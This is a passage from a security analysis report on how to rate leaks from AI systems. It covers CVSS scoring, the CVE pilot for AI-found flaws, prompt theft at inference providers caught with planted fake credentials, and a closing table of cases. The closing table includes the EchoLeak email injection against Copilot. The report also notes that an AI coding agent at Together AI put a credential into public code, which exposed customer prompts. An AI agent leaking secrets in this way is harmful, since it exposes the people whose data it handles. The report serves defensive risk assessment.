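A limit on queries can also cap the harm, because each yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit. But for many leaks, nobody has proved a useful limit. For example, the belief that outsiders can't get past the final layer of a commercial model rests mainly on the failure of known methods. An analyst should record that belief as a dated assumption.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

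The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate the severity of a software flaw, on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains it and defines the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether data can be altered) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The analyst assumes that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and that the system is in a vulnerable configuration.

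Organisations that use the software can adjust the score for their own defences, the importance of their data and reports of real attacks. If they enter nothing about real attacks, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which attacks have occurred.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) tells analysts to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one example, a web server reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The analyst counts the loss of the password but not control of the server, because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a login prompt. If the password leaks instead to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, the analyst counts full control.

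FIRST designed CVSS to score single flaws, but also explains how to score a chain of them. In its example, one flaw lets an outsider run code on a machine, and another lets someone on that machine do much more damage.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B | Chain of B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | On the machine | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Account needed | Ordinary | None | None |
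| Victim's involvement | None | Limited | Limited |
| Harm | High | Low | High |

Exploiting B gives an attacker the local access that A requires, so the chain has B's conditions for exploitation and A's harm. FIRST also asks analysts to list each flaw with its own score alongside the chain's score.

Scoring the chain works well for a leak such as the memory address in vLLM. The address does little harm alone, so the leak would probably get a low rating for confidentiality impact. An overflow that needs the address would get a high rating for difficulty, because the attacker has to defeat address randomisation. Only a score for the chain reflects that the leak gives the attacker the address needed to exploit the overflow.

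### Where CVSS fits badly

CVSS is awkward to apply to leaks that build up over many queries. For availability, FIRST explicitly counts repetition, so an analyst can rate the harm as high if each attack uses up a little memory and many attacks stop the service. The confidentiality definitions have no equivalent wording. An analyst might rate the loss from Vaudenay's padding oracle as low if they score a single answer, but would rate it as high if they score the whole decrypted message. Scoring the whole message seems better because FIRST asks for the final outcome, but the analyst has to show that the attacker can send enough queries.

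Chance is also difficult to score, because the rating for attack complexity leaves out how long an attack takes and how many attempts it needs. If success depends on luck, the analyst can record that special conditions are present, but that entry is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in a million attempts. The chaining method doesn't multiply probabilities either. In FIRST's example, the chain takes all its conditions from flaw B, so any luck that flaw A required might not be counted in the score.

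The value of some secrets depends on context that the software's developer can't know. Revealing whether a record is in a dataset matters far more for patients than for photos of frogs. A hospital can raise the confidentiality rating for its own system, but the published CVSS base score won't include that change. FIRST also excludes the number of affected customers and their financial losses from CVSS.

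An analyst can't multiply a CVSS score by a probability to get an expected loss, because the scores rank severity by expert opinion. A 9 isn't three times as bad as a 3. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, and experts compared the sets in pairs. The group then ranked the sets with the Elo method, which is used for chess players. Five members marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

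Version 0.8 of the *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, released in March 2026, adds factors for AI, such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors suit an assistant that reads email and sends data out, but they would help little with a slow leak from a filter. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposed scale for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety rules. The scale is based on capability gained, scope and ease of use.

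### Rules for reporting flaws

The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of software flaws, and approved organisations assign the catalogue numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for leading AI companies that want to number flaws their models find in other people's software. The company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check the finding and, for medium and high severity flaws, follow a documented disclosure process. It should also propose a fix where it can. If the supplier doesn't assign numbers itself and nobody else has assigned one within 72 hours, the AI company may do so and publish.

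The pilot also requires realism: the company must not assign a number to a flaw that untrusted input could reach only in an unsupported or practically irrelevant installation. Under CVSS, by contrast, an analyst assumes the vulnerable configuration, however rare it is. The two rules can be used together, the first to decide which flaws deserve a record and the second to rate those that get one.

A test of realism could wrongly exclude a partial leak that becomes dangerous only when combined with a flaw nobody has found yet. Green found that encrypted reasoning worked across accounts, and Anthropic saw no security implications. The same weakness later let Panfilov and colleagues read strangers' credentials. A report on a partial leak should therefore name the kind of flaw that would make it dangerous. FIRST already lets analysts list general types of flaw that attackers often chain with the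 one being scored.

The pilot covers records and disclosure but not rewards. Companies that resell access to models have also begun to set rules for their suppliers. OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it now requires validation before a supplier that lost its "zero data retention" label can get it back. The label means the supplier does not routinely store prompts and replies. OpenRouter had previously relied on suppliers' promises, but outside researchers found that some suppliers were not keeping them.

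### The argument that these attacks are unrealistic

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that attacks on trained models are much less effective in practice than the research suggests. Someone with only the model still has to attack it, and each main kind of attack has limits. According to the paper, European regulation nevertheless treats releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data.

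Suppose an attacker knows a neighbour's age, job and postcode and wants to find out whether the neighbour was in the training data. If the data covers only part of the population, a matching record could belong to someone else with the same details, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being there. If the data covers everyone, confirming membership tells the attacker nothing new. The attacker could still learn the neighbour's income, but only if all the matching records have similar incomes. Domingo-Ferrer notes that most published attacks use data that covers only part of a population and may contain varied values.

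Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review of membership attacks that set four conditions for a convincing result. The target model must not be overfitted and must be accurate enough to compete with other models, and the attack must be reliable and must not need excessive resources. None of the reviewed attacks met all four conditions. The low success of LiRA on well-trained image classifiers fits this finding.

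Rebuilding records by testing every possibility is harder still. If a record has d attributes, and attribute i has |A_i| possible values, the attacker needs

|A₁| × |A₂| × … × |A_d|

tests. With 100 ages, 1,000 jobs, 10,000 postcodes and 1,000 income levels, that is a trillion. The attacker could test only the likeliest combinations, but those are the least revealing, because unusual records are usually the sensitive ones. An attack that produces a plausible image or sentence without a membership test leaves another problem, since the attacker can't tell whether it was really in the training data.

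Attacks that infer a general property of the dataset, such as whether most of its images show white men, usually reveal nothing about a particular person. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that severely reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary.

Attackers' behaviour also supports the sceptics. Evtimov and colleagues found that simple attacks on deployed systems were more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop. They advise comparing what an attacker would gain with the resources the attack would require. Stealing a password often compares better on that measure. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes three thefts of AI services, one costing an organisation nearly $1 million and another using a stolen key to consume $600,000 of credits. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* reports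 11,496 working keys to AI companies' services in public training datasets. Anyone could get those keys by downloading the data, without attacking a model.

### Replies to the sceptics

The argument about the neighbour sets a high standard because it depends on whether the attacker can be certain. An insurer or blackmailer might act on an 80% chance. Deniability also weakens as the attacker knows more. Many people share an age, job and postcode, but hardly anyone shares a complete medical form or a long private letter. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

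The argument from the number of possible records is correct when a test can only confirm a whole record, but it fails when a system confirms pieces of one, as the output filter did. Domingo-Ferrer examines attacks on trained models, so the argument doesn't cover the filters, caches and network connections around them. Attackers can also confirm that they have the right password or key by trying it, which removes their uncertainty about success.

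Defenders of worst-case analysis add that attacks improve. For instance, OpenAI repaired its encrypted reasoning in August 2026, but there was a working bypass by October. Repairs can make attacks much more expensive, though, as the restrictions on logit bias did. An analyst should therefore ask whether a defence removes the information or only blocks the current attack.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk, such as the users with unusual records in the audit by Aketi and colleagues. This agrees with Domingo-Ferrer's own point that unusual records are more sensitive.

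The argument that released data can't be recalled is most persuasive for personal information. Truffle Security found a Brazilian lending company's working cloud key in a public collection of chatbot conversations, because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. Others had already copied the collection about 18 times. The company can cancel the key, but a patient whose diagnosis leaked this way would have no similar remedy. The argument is weaker for a model's width, which loses its value when the developer replaces the model.

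Domingo-Ferrer's conclusion seems reasonable for a model trained once on varied public data but badly wrong for a model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes. Domingo-Ferrer cites evidence that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable than pretrained ones, so the disagreement is largely about which of these cases regulators should treat as typical.

### Prompt theft at inference providers

Services such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to many inference providers, which are companies that run models for others. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published direct evidence about real attackers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, including keys to empty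 accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If anyone used a link or key, Dragos could tell that someone had read that prompt.

Attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the thief tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users to the accounts.

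Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap AI access switched on logging and read what customers sent. One seller, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. Another service had sent some of the traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax later said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached outsiders. An automatic scanner could explain many such visits, but it would not easily explain another case Dragos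 found. Someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

The planted keys prove that thieves stole and used secrets from prompts. Dragos inferred that the thieves had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed those prompts alongside the bait. This strong inference doesn't show how many customers lost data or what harm followed. At least three providers were breached, and there may be more, because a thief who read the prompts without using a planted key or link would have gone unnoticed.

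Other companies disclosed similar losses that month. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes a real attack that began when an AI coding agent at Together AI put a credential in public code. An outsider used the credential to open a private store of customers' prompts, which contained five of the researchers' fake credentials. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a second security incident at Fireworks AI exposed customer data as well as chats.

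NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack through SGLang, a program that does the same job as vLLM. The intruder exploited a flaw to run code on a server, where they could have watched users' requests, including those in the service's confidential mode. They also downloaded account details for about 100 users. A flaw in serving software can therefore expose private data, which is the wider risk in the vLLM case, although nothing in the report suggests that this intruder needed a leaked memory address.

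These cases support the sceptics' view of how attackers work. The thieves used break-ins, logging and exposed credentials, and there is no sign that they measured token lengths or ran membership tests. But the cases are also evidence that some people want the contents of prompts. Partial leaks that could reveal a working credential deserve the most attention, because thieves who obtained one quickly tried to use it.

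### Repaired flaws with no known victims

Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak or its successors, and the same is true of many leaks that researchers reported before their repair. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. Let u be the analyst's initial estimate of the chance that someone used the flaw, and d the chance that such use would have come to light. After no sign of an attack, the estimate becomes

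u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)]

If u is 20% and d is 90%, the estimate falls to 2.4%. If d is 10%, the estimate falls only to 18%, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the lack of known victims.

For an observer who only records encrypted traffic, as in Whisper Leak, d is close to zero. It is probably also low for the Copilot chains. Three hosting companies failed to notice break-ins, which suggests that d can be low even for much cruder attacks. Planting fake credentials in test prompts, private files and filter lists raises d and gives an operator better grounds for saying that nobody has exploited a leak.

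OpenAI reported a campaign against its models' hidden reasoning, so at least one leak from a model's outputs has had real attackers. Copying a model's abilities can justify a large budget and many queries, and an analyst who assumed that every attacker was an ordinary thief would have missed these attackers.

### Cheaper ways to find and join flaws

AI tools mainly reduce the cost of finding a flaw or a chain. Let D be that cost, c the further cost of attacking each target, and v the average gain per target, counting failures. If v is greater than c, the attack pays when the number of targets exceeds

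D / (v − c)

Suppose each target yields $40 on average and costs $10 to attack. A chain that takes $60,000 of expert work to find is profitable only if there are more than 2,000 targets. If an AI tool finds it for $3,000, just over 100 targets are enough, so small companies and less common software become worth attacking. If each target costs $50 to attack, the chain is never profitable, however little it costs to find.

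Official bodies are already preparing for more flaws to be found. The CVE Program created its pilot because AI companies may find flaws faster and in greater numbers than its existing process can handle. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that NIST wants to rebuild the US vulnerability database with AI-driven research in mind. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the CVE catalogue had gained more than 100,000 entries that year by mid-November. In April 2023, it had fewer than 200,000 in total. AI doesn't account for all of the increase, and the count doesn't show how many flaws are useful to an attacker.

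The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a working example, an automated system that two researchers built to find flaws that companies pay outsiders to report. It found 126 in five months. A second program, which tried to disprove each finding, cut the share of false ones from 80% to 60%. That halves the number of findings a person has to check for each real flaw, from 5 to 2.5. Cato's researchers likewise used AI agents to adjust their tests of Copilot. There is less evidence from actual thieves. The attacker in Dragos's largest case brought in an AI-driven hacking tool on November 1 but used it only to check that stolen keys still worked.

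Easier discovery of flaws also helps defenders who search their own systems first, and the CVE pilot asks AI companies to propose a fix with each flaw where possible. But a fix protects only those who install it. An analyst should no longer rate a chain as unlikely just because finding it would take rare skill. The analyst can still reasonably rely on a limit that discovery can't change, such as a query cap that the operator enforces or a proof that covers the whole system.

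### Comparing the leaks

The table rates one case of each kind as researchers found it, before any repair. A high rating means an outsider could realistically take over accounts or servers or steal important private data. A moderate rating means serious harm requires an unusual target or a special position, and a low rating means the attacker gains little. "None known" means only that there is no public report of an attack.

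| Leak | What researchers showed | What else an attacker would need | Known real use | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory address in a vLLM error | Possible positions fell from 4 billion to about 8 | A separate memory flaw, which the affected versions had | None known the day after publication | High |
| Final layer of a commercial model | Recovery of the whole layer from two small models for under $20 | Access to the inner layers, to get the rest of the model | None known | Low |
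| Membership in OLMo 2's training data | A test caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate | The document, its token probabilities, a close reference model and a dataset where membership is sensitive | None known | Moderate |
| Output filter | Recovery of about 90% of 1,000 private keys | Private keys on the filter's list and about 340,000 queries per key | None known | Moderate |
| Encrypted traffic (Whisper Leak) | Near-perfect recognition of one narrow topic for 17 of 28 models | A place on the network and a way to check flagged users | None known, but an observer would leave no trace | Moderate |
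| Shared cache | Reliable confirmation that another user had sent a text | The exact text and a cache shared with the victim | None known | Low |
| Encrypted reasoning blocks | Recovery of working text and strangers' credentials | A published or stolen session, and credentials that still work | A campaign to copy hidden reasoning, but no known theft of credentials | High |
| Copilot and outside email (EchoLeak) | Internal data reached an outside server without a click | An employee who asks Copilot a question that retrieves the email | None known | High |
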